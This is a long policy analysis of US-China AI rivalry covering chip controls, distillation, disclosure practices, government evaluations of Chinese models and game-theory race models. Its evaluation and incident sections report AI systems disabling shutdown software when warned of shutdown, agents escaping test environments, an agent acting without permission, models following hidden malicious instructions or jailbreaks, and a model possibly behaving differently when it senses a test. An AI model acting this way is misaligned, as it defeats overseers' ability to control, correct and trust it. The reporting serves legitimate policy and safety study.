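In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing AI trade secrets. He had secretly worked with two China-based companies while at Google. A judge later dismissed the espionage counts, which require proof that the accused meant to benefit a foreign government, and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The theft convictions stand, but the case has not established a link to the Chinese state. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to ETV Bharat's *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026).

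On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's startup and four other Chinese companies. It said the startup had knowingly taken part in the theft or benefited from it, which is an administrative finding, not a court verdict. A day later the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the order warned that DeepSeek's model could send government employees' data to servers in China, where the state could legally obtain it. This warning concerns a possible risk and does not depend on any theft having occurred.

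The largest accusation concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many thousands of questions, collects its answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. Companies routinely distill their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, often through accounts that hide who is asking. The developer takes no files from the competitor's computers, so people can dispute whether this is "theft" even when the facts are clear.

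Anthropic said in September that it had counted nearly 200 million uses of its Claude models connected with suspected distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI blamed companies including Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies the accusations and says its Kimi K3 improved because of changes to the model's design.

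Both American companies compete with the developers they accuse, and the figure of 200 million is Anthropic's own. An unnamed insider gave the accusations some support, telling Reuters that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models for distillation because Claude and ChatGPT had become harder to use. Some distillation probably took place, but the public cannot tell how much it contributed to any Chinese model. Redesigning a model and copying a rival's answers can both improve it, so Moonshot could be right about its design and still be wrong to deny copying.

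Washington had been fairly cautious about punishing distillation. As of mid-October, it had not placed any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Foreign companies on the list need licences for American technology. Anthropic had meanwhile introduced its own defences, including one that stops users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to draw out a model's reasoning.

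### The suspicions around Nvidia's chief executive

Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, spent more than $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips over two years. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) notes that Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

The public record establishes the affair, the resignation and the purchases, but not that the woman was a spy, that Huang gave her any secrets or that Megaspeed broke the law. Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. But Trump had pressed Nvidia to take Huang back, so his statement is not conclusive. A committee of Nvidia's independent directors is still investigating, and three House committees arranged to interview Huang, according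 to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

The suspicions affected policy before anyone had proved them. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said the Huang affair greatly affected the government's willingness to issue the data-centre rule. Nvidia had lobbied against such a rule, and Huang was among the best-known opponents of strict chip controls. His disgrace weakened that opposition for about eleven days, and Washington released the rule on the fourth day.

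### Does an American lead help or hinder talks?

Bessent thinks the US lead in AI makes talks with China possible. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that China was willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. On this view, the trailing country agrees to talk because it fears what the leader might build, and the leader can talk because it will stay ahead even after a small disclosure. Controls that preserve the lead therefore support the dialogue.

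The record partly fits Bessent's explanation. China agreed to talks in 2023 and 2026 while it was behind. But it was also behind throughout 2025, when there were no official AI talks, so an American lead is not enough to produce them. The difference in 2026 was that Washington had begun to want talks, largely because of Mythos. Bessent's explanation also gives Beijing little reason to invest in the dialogue. If the Americans will talk only while they are ahead, China can expect the talks to become less useful to it as it catches up.

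Trump draws a different conclusion from America's lead. In May he postponed signing an order on AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", though he signed a voluntary version within two weeks, and in September he said he was "not looking to open it up". A leader who thinks this way sees any disclosure as helping China catch up. Bessent has still discussed incidents and general testing practice, which reveal little about how American models work. But Trump's view would rule out exchanging information about capabilities, so the Americans would have little to offer if they asked China for that information.

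### Do controls give Washington leverage?

A control gives Washington leverage only if it would relax the control in return for something. American officials said that chips were not on the agenda of the AI talks, but Washington has relaxed an export control as part of a deal before. After the Busan meeting, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, while China paused its own measures. The exchange shows that Washington can get concessions from Beijing by relaxing export controls, although in that case it got access to minerals and no commitment on AI.

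Washington has not used H200 sales to bargain for transparency. The main licence conditions protect American supply and guard against misuse of the chips, but none requires Chinese buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities or report accidents. Trump also asked for nothing in return when he suggested that China might get Blackwell chips in a few years. If Beijing expects to get older chips without making concessions, it has less reason to offer transparency in exchange for them.

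The licences due by 17 February offer another chance, because the bureau has promised to consider each case and has not said it will refuse them all. It could approve a data centre that serves a Chinese developer if the developer agrees to share certain safety test results. But Beijing would probably object to a foreign government supervising Chinese companies through their data centre providers, and each approval would help a competitor train a better model.

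### Do controls persuade Beijing that safety is a pretext?

Critics of the chip controls argue that they convince Beijing that safety talks are a form of containment. Chinese officials have some grounds for thinking so. On 10 November the Treasury proposed exchanging safety practices, and the data-centre rule it helped write was released six days later. The Treasury may have been sincere in both, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether it wanted to make Chinese AI safer or slow its development.

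According to Fedasiuk, the White House stated in the autumn that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, and in November Thailand appeared on the list of countries that need licences. Safety researchers might want to know where a model was trained and with how much computing power, because both help them judge what it can do and who is responsible for it. But a Chinese developer now has good reason to expect that Washington would use this information to cut off its supply of chips, so even a developer with nothing to hide about safety has a reason to withhold it.

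### What happened to the talks after each new control

The sequence of events mostly suggests that chip controls did not convince Beijing that safety talks were worthless. If they had, Beijing would likely have abandoned the talks after the most damaging controls.

| American measure | What followed |
|---|---|
| October 2023: tighter chip rules | Biden and Xi agreed to AI talks three weeks later |
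| December 2024: further chip rules | China banned three minerals the next day; no AI talks were under way |
| 31 May 2026: guidance on Chinese subsidiaries | AI talks opened in September, about two months later than Bessent had predicted |
| June 2026: order suspending foreigners' access to Anthropic models | The same talks went ahead |
| 19–20 October 2026: sanctions and DeepSeek order | China protested but urged Washington to use the AI dialogue |
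| 16 November 2026: data-centre rule | Trump and Xi discussed AI three days later |

The October case is the most informative because the ministry could have used the dialogue as a threat. Instead, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the ministry called the American measures malicious and discriminatory but said in the same statement that it hoped Washington would "make good use of" the dialogue. Beijing evidently saw the talks as a place to complain about restrictions, which gives it a reason to keep attending even when it is angry. The delay after May is harder to interpret, but no official on either side blamed it on the guidance, and the two governments had not fixed a date.

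The talks that did stop did so for other reasons. Geneva had no second round at least partly because the two sides disagreed about whether existing controls belonged on the agenda. China left the cyber working group in 2014 over the indictment of its officers, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2014 Washington accused serving officers of theft, whereas the October 2026 sanctions named companies. An indictment of Chinese officials over distillation or the Nvidia affair could therefore endanger the AI dialogue more than another chip rule would, even if it did much less harm to China's industry.

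Six measures are too few to prove that the dialogue will last, and Xi had other reasons for restraint, including the trade truce. Beijing also gives up very little by attending while the talks require so little of it. The events show that controls and talks can coexist. They provide much less evidence about whether controls would allow inspections or shared test results, because neither government has yet been willing to offer them.

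### The split in Trump's cabinet

In announcing the November rule, Commerce distanced itself from it unusually openly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Days earlier, Bessent had said he was frustrated by Commerce's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips, and Trump himself had reportedly put off tougher limits. Asked about the divisions before he flew to Shenzhen, Trump said he did not want to "insult China just before you get there".

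Bessent is the administration's main negotiator on AI and also one of its stricter officials on chips. This combination could give the president more to offer China. Members of Congress who distrust the Commerce Department might accept a safety agreement more readily from Bessent if he had just tightened chip controls. He is also well placed to offer export licences and ask for transparency in the same conversation, if Trump let him.

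For now the split seems more useful for avoiding a breakdown than for making a deal. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg (via The Straits Times) that Beijing blames the divisions for the latest curbs and so has an incentive to protect its relationship with Trump. But they also limit what Trump can credibly promise. If a department can write a new restriction in the week of a summit, Beijing has to discount any American assurance meant to hold after the president's attention moves elsewhere. Chinese negotiators would be unwise to reveal anything sensitive in return for such an assurance.

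### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, told Bloomberg that they were signalling that they would try to make the administration enforce or restore strict controls on advanced AI chips. After Nvidia reinstated Huang, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised to investigate anyone "selling out our national security for financial gain".

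Congress could narrow Trump's options most by turning regulations into law. He opened H200 sales and suspended the affiliates rule without a vote, and he could reverse either decision or use it as a bargaining chip. He would lose that freedom over H200 sales if Congress banned them by statute. He could veto the bill, and Democrats alone could not override him, but chip controls have supporters in his own party. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, says the United States must not lose the AI race to its "biggest adversary". The MATCH Act, a pending bill on chipmaking equipment that could bind ASML, would similarly create restrictions that Trump could not bargain away at a summit. Even without a new law, hearings on Nvidia would make it politically harder for him to give China more chips as part of a deal.

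The new majorities could also help. Trump has said he is open to working with Democrats on guardrails, and some Democrats want much stronger ones. If Congress required American developers to report serious incidents to the government, a president could send reliable information through the incident channel without depending on what each company chose to reveal. Such a law would not need to mention China, so its supporters would not have to defend a concession to Beijing. It would also make an American promise of early warning easier to believe, since a later president could not cancel the reporting requirement unilaterally.

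## How much do the two countries already disclose about their AI?

American companies publish more about the dangers of their models, while Chinese companies more often release the models themselves. Each country can therefore learn a good deal about the other's AI without any agreement. Chinese officials can read how an American company tested whether its model could help someone make a weapon, but they usually cannot examine the model. American officials can download and test many of the best Chinese models, but they often cannot find out what tests the developer ran.

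### American system cards and state laws

Leading American companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, the tests it went through and its safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is a detailed example. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic asked nine biologists and two chemists to try to get the model's help with weapons. The scientists found it good at pulling together published research but weak at anything new. The card also reports that the model solved 96 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, and that Anthropic had experimented with reducing its cyber abilities during training.

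The companies choose these tests and score the results themselves. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine developers, and the experts found almost no truly independent review of any developer's tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff were already using its model widely before outsiders finished testing it. A card published on release day may therefore come months too late for a rival worried about what a company is running internally.

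Since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The office keeps those reports confidential, so foreign readers benefit much more from the published summaries, though companies can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. New York and Illinois have similar laws, but there is no comprehensive federal law.

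The US federal government also tests AI models itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests some American models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, for example, includes CAISI evaluations of biological and cyber risks. CAISI publishes detailed scores for Chinese models, but the public mostly sees its findings on American models in the companies' summaries.

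### What Chinese companies tell their regulators

Chinese companies have to tell their government a good deal about their AI, but most of it never reaches the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to assess its safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration. The agency publishes a list of registered services (346 by the end of March 2025) but not the assessments.

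Companies usually follow a national standard for these assessments. They put at least 2,000 questions to the model, which must answer acceptably at least 90 per cent of the time. In a separate test, it must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules. It mainly covers political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no national rule or standard in China on how to assess frontier risks, such as help with biological weapons. The US government would therefore learn little about the dangers that worry it most, even if China handed over every registration file.

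TC260's September framework describes such dangers, but it places no mandatory duties on developers based on how capable their models are. The rules on incident reporting are stricter. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that a 2025 regulation requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, though not to the public. Colville also describes how Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, but later took it down and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

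### Chinese pledges and Chinese testers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangers and be more open about their safety work, but the commitments carried no penalties. By mid-2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks, which set out the abilities a developer considers too dangerous to release without further safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one, although each had weakened or dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its models became too dangerous.

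The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute that helps run the alliance, tests Chinese models itself. In July 2025 it rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It put one in its safest category, three at low risk and nine at medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which adds that the academy anonymized most of the results it reported. Readers can therefore learn that some Chinese models have serious weaknesses, but they generally can't tell which ones.

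China also has a counterpart to other countries' government safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading universities and laboratories launched in February 2025. It mainly represents Chinese researchers internationally. It has no known power to demand access to a company's models, so it cannot fully match CAISI's role in the United States.

The most informative Chinese testing comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for dangers that should halt a model's development or release. The laboratory then tested around 20 Chinese and Western models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed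 the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the one for biological and chemical risks. Import AI, an American newsletter, said the findings resembled those of Western laboratories.

### Six developers compared

The table covers three leading developers from each country. The Future of Life Institute scored them on a scale where 4.3 is an A+, using evidence up to June 2026.

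| Developer | Score | Weights | Account of training | Published biological and cyber danger tests | Incidents made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Closed | Outline | Detailed | Several involving its agents |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Closed, except smaller models | Outline | Detailed | Several, plus regular reports on misuse |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Closed, except smaller models | Outline | Detailed | Reports on hackers' misuse of its models |
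| Z.ai | 0.88 | Mostly open | Technical reports | No details for GLM-5, beyond a score for finding software flaws | Removed its list of software flaws |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | Many open, top models often closed | Reports on many open models | None for Qwen 3.5 Max | An agent that acted without permission |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Open | Detailed technical reports | None for V4 | No regular public reports known |

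The contrast between open Chinese weights and published American tests largely holds for these six companies, but not for every company in the two countries. The American company xAI scored 0.65, below Z.ai and Alibaba. Chinese companies also disclose more about the computing power they use, which safety scores tend not to measure. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, for instance, gave the number of chips used and the hours they ran. The leading American companies generally keep these figures secret.

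In the largest count of Chinese disclosures, SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine had results available by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm did not count general claims to have tested a model.

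That percentage probably makes Chinese companies look worse than a count of their main models would. According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model as a separate release and did not apply the main model's results to the others. It had no comparable figure for American companies and warned that a company could have run tests without publishing them. A more telling finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together.

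Reports on how people misuse AI show a similar difference. The American Security Project's *ASP AI Imperative 2030 Report Reveals Divide Between US and China* found in December 2025 that about 80 per cent of leading American AI companies published information on new threats, while none of the top 15 Chinese companies published an equivalent report. But the Washington think tank chose the Chinese companies by stock-market value, which left out private developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

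American companies have lately been most open about incidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its own agents. No federal law required these disclosures. Colville found that Chinese technical papers describe milder problems, such as agents that used network access left open to them or crashed a company's own systems. He found no Chinese account of an agent escaping a properly secured environment, which could mean that no agent has done so or that nobody has published a case.

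American companies are not more open in every area, though. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, experts who contributed to an earlier edition of the institute's index praised China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents. They thought these rules gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline of accountability in some areas. But the companies are accountable to the Chinese state, and the rules give foreigners little to read.

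### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. Most of these models have open weights, so CAISI's staff can run them on American computers without asking the developer.

The first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI also tested security by hiding malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek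 model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

The first of these results matters to any business that gives a DeepSeek agent access to its email. The second is less alarming than it looks, because a determined criminal can remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had chosen the benchmarks in advance, and it kept the tasks in two of them out of public view so that developers could not train on the answers. It then combined the results with a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is

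1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converted the abilities into scores of 800 for DeepSeek V4 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4's. CAISI judged that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which is eight months older, and so put the Chinese lag at eight months.

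DeepSeek estimated in its own technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind American models, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI made the disagreement look bigger by pointing out that V4 seemed level with American models only two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected. Both agreed that V4 was behind, and their estimates of the lag differed by a few months.

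The measured gap between American and Chinese models can vary greatly with the choice of test. On one mathematics benchmark, V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On CAISI's hacking challenges, V4 scored about 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71. In October the state-run China Daily reported a gap of about 3 per cent between the two countries' best models, the smallest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). A gap that small is compatible with a lag of many months, because all good models score close to the maximum on an easy test. By late November, after tighter chip rules and new defences against distillation, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible lag at up to nine months.

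CAISI has also tested for things that developers did not report. Z.ai published no results on how well GLM-5.2 resists hidden malicious instructions, so CAISI tried 31 known attacks on it. CAISI also measured political censorship in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English.

The most worrying of the five evaluations was of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which CAISI tested with the UK AI Security Institute. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never took full control of the program, while the best American models did so on about 20. But in one attempt out of ten, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*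 (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so K3 might do worse against a real company. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities, not the safety of their public versions.

### How Chinese experts have responded

The Chinese responses on record are more about who sets the tests than about the scores. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, said in May that the two countries should exchange evaluation methods on equal terms. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes her as writing that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments that Washington alone had defined.

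Cai did not mention CAISI, but its work gives her argument some support. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". CAISI also scores models on how often they repeat Chinese Communist Party narratives. American buyers may well want to know that, but a Chinese regulator would hardly accept it as a shared measure of safety.

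The Beijing journal Wenhua Zongheng (文化纵横) was more hostile. In September it translated a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. The journal wrote in an introduction, carried by the Chinese business site Huxiu, that American hawks use such "security threats" to lobby for suppressing China.

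Chinese testers have nevertheless reported some serious problems. In October Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The figure fell to 2 per cent when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The Chinese government would find it hard to dismiss a Chinese group's findings as American hostility. DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money or special access, and an American tester could repeat the experiment.

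### Is testing a rival's open model a substitute for cooperation?

Testing is better than dialogue for measuring what a released model can do. American officials would have little reason to believe a Chinese official's account of DeepSeek V4, and they don't need one because CAISI can run the model as often as it likes.

But CAISI can test only what Chinese companies release, and they could release less. Chinese developers began publishing weights when they were far behind and many were building on Meta's open Llama model, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sees a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models, and says the effort to make money from them has begun. On either explanation, a company that caught up or found enough paying customers would have less reason to give away its best model.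 Washington would then lose its best evidence of how good Chinese models are at the time it most wanted to know.

Testers can also miss problems in a model they have. Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use. The House committee makes a similar point about Chinese models in general. If a developer had trained a model to misbehave only after a rare phrase, an outsider might never try that phrase. Information about the training data would help, but outsiders would have to get that from the developer. They also can't tell from the weights whether a company has had an accident or what it is building next.

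Access is also uneven. Chinese institutes can download OpenAI's smaller open-weight models but not its best ones, nor any version of Claude, so they have to rely mostly on what American companies write about themselves. Beijing therefore has more to gain than Washington from exchanging information about capabilities, while Washington has more reason to ask about incidents and internal tests.

Good measurements have not reassured Americans either. In June, days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Axios called China's progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, argues that evaluations have shown Chinese models behind for a year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up. Qian attributes this to fears about China's other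 supposed advantages, which benchmarks do not measure.

Testing alone also cannot fix a problem. The British and American institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed it to attack a network. They published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Those four days were the last chance to strengthen the safeguards before the release, but the institutes' assessment mentions no contact with Moonshot or Chinese regulators about the problem.

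## Does knowing more about a rival make an AI race safer?

Knowing more about a rival can make an AI race safer or more dangerous, depending mostly on what each side learns. If two hostile, closely matched rivals learn each other's capabilities, both may cut corners on safety to win. If each can see whether the other is keeping a promise, each can stay careful for as long as the other does. But an inspector with enough access to check this may also see secrets worth exploiting. Scholars have worked out these points with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

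### A race in which caution takes time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

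Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Taken literally, Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins would put e close to 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The trailing team therefore holds back only if

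s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, or full safety if d is at least as large as e.

If the leading team is ahead by 0.2 and enmity (e) is 0.5, it can set safety as high as 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The trailing team would get 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by overtaking and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake. If e is 1, the leader can set safety no higher than 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Both safety levels match the formula in Armstrong and colleagues, which divides the top team's lead by enmity.

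Doubling the lead therefore improves safety as much as halving the enmity. This gives some support to Americans who want to stay ahead, but a larger lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take precautions rather than to go faster.

### When ignorance is safer

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. Capabilities fall at random between 0 and a number μ. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

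| Enmity and μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest, but governments can't return to it. Washington and Beijing can only move between the last two columns, where extra knowledge can make the race either safer or more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and a weak team seldom wins unless its rival is weak too. When teams know both capabilities, even two strong teams will cut corners on safety if they find that they are close. Shared knowledge does more good in the bottom row, where enmity is lower and skimping on safety helps a team win, because a trailing team that can see the gap is more likely to decide that the race isn't worth the risk.

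When everyone's capability is known, extra competitors raise the chance of disaster. With e and μ both at 1, it is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. This is worrying for the United States and China, which each have several leading developers.

### How much does a small lead decide?

In the 2013 model the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If one country's score is ahead by g, its chance of winning is

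1 / (1 + exp(−m × g)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 per cent when m is 6 and 98 per cent when m is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness (m) is high. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer when m exceeds about 6. Below that, skimping on safety adds little to a country's chance of winning, so even close rivals stay fairly careful, and rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. Above it, a tiny advantage settles the race, so rivals who know they are close have a strong reason to give up safety for speed.

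Nobody can measure m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking instead at how certain people are about what success requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments had become much more certain. The United States then shifted its spending towards speed, and the Manhattan Project went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

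By this measure AI has probably become more decisive, since developers now have a fair idea of what more computing power will do for a model. But Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, which suggests that being first has not settled much so far. The two governments' beliefs about whether the race is decisive may matter more than whether it is. A president who says that "whoever wins AI wins" is describing a decisive race, and he might cut corners to win it even if he is wrong.

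The historical cases in the same article fit the theory, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they don't test it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented much of that race. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, also in 1957, instead made Washington hurry by showing that the United States was narrowly behind.

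Khrushchev's boast also shows how a claim differs from information, since it frightened the Americans but didn't help them learn where they stood. Bessent's and Trump's unexplained estimates of the American lead in AI have the same weakness, and Chinese officials would be unwise to plan around them.

Two further results complicate the case for a large lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser can cause a disaster too, because each country then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This condition fits AI fairly well, since both American and Chinese models escaped test environments in 2026. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is more reassuring about moderate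 rivals, because in its model the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### Watching conduct instead of capability

In these race models, each team chooses its safety level once, before it can see whether its rival is careful. It can therefore use information only to judge how much it would gain by cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that countries would use information differently if they could make agreements, because each could then base its own behaviour on what the other did.

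Suppose Washington and Beijing agree that their companies will test every frontier model for dangerous cyber abilities before using it widely. Each country gets a payoff of R in each period when both comply and P when both race. A country that secretly skips the tests while the other complies gets T. If T is greater than R, and R is greater than P, each country is tempted to cheat even though both do better by complying than by racing.

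Let q be the value a government places on the next period compared with the present one, so that q = 0.9 means it counts a gain next period as worth 90 per cent of the same gain now. If both sides comply for ever, each gets R/(1 − q). If one cheats and the other takes k periods to notice, the cheat gets T for k periods and then P for ever, because the other side stops complying. The total is

[T(1 − q^k) + P × q^k] / (1 − q).

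Complying is at least as good as cheating when

q^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and q = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since q^k is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, the agreement holds if cheating is detected within six periods, but not if detection takes seven. Compliance is worth 30 in total to each country, while cheating is worth about 28.7 if the other side notices after six periods and about 30.9 if it notices after seven.

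The tolerable lag shrinks quickly as cheating becomes more attractive. If T rises from 5 to 7, the agreement fails if detection takes four periods. The same happens if T stays at 5 but q falls to 0.8, as it might if a government expects the race to end soon or doubts it will still be in office. If a period is a month, detection would have to come within about half a year in the best case and within three months in the others.

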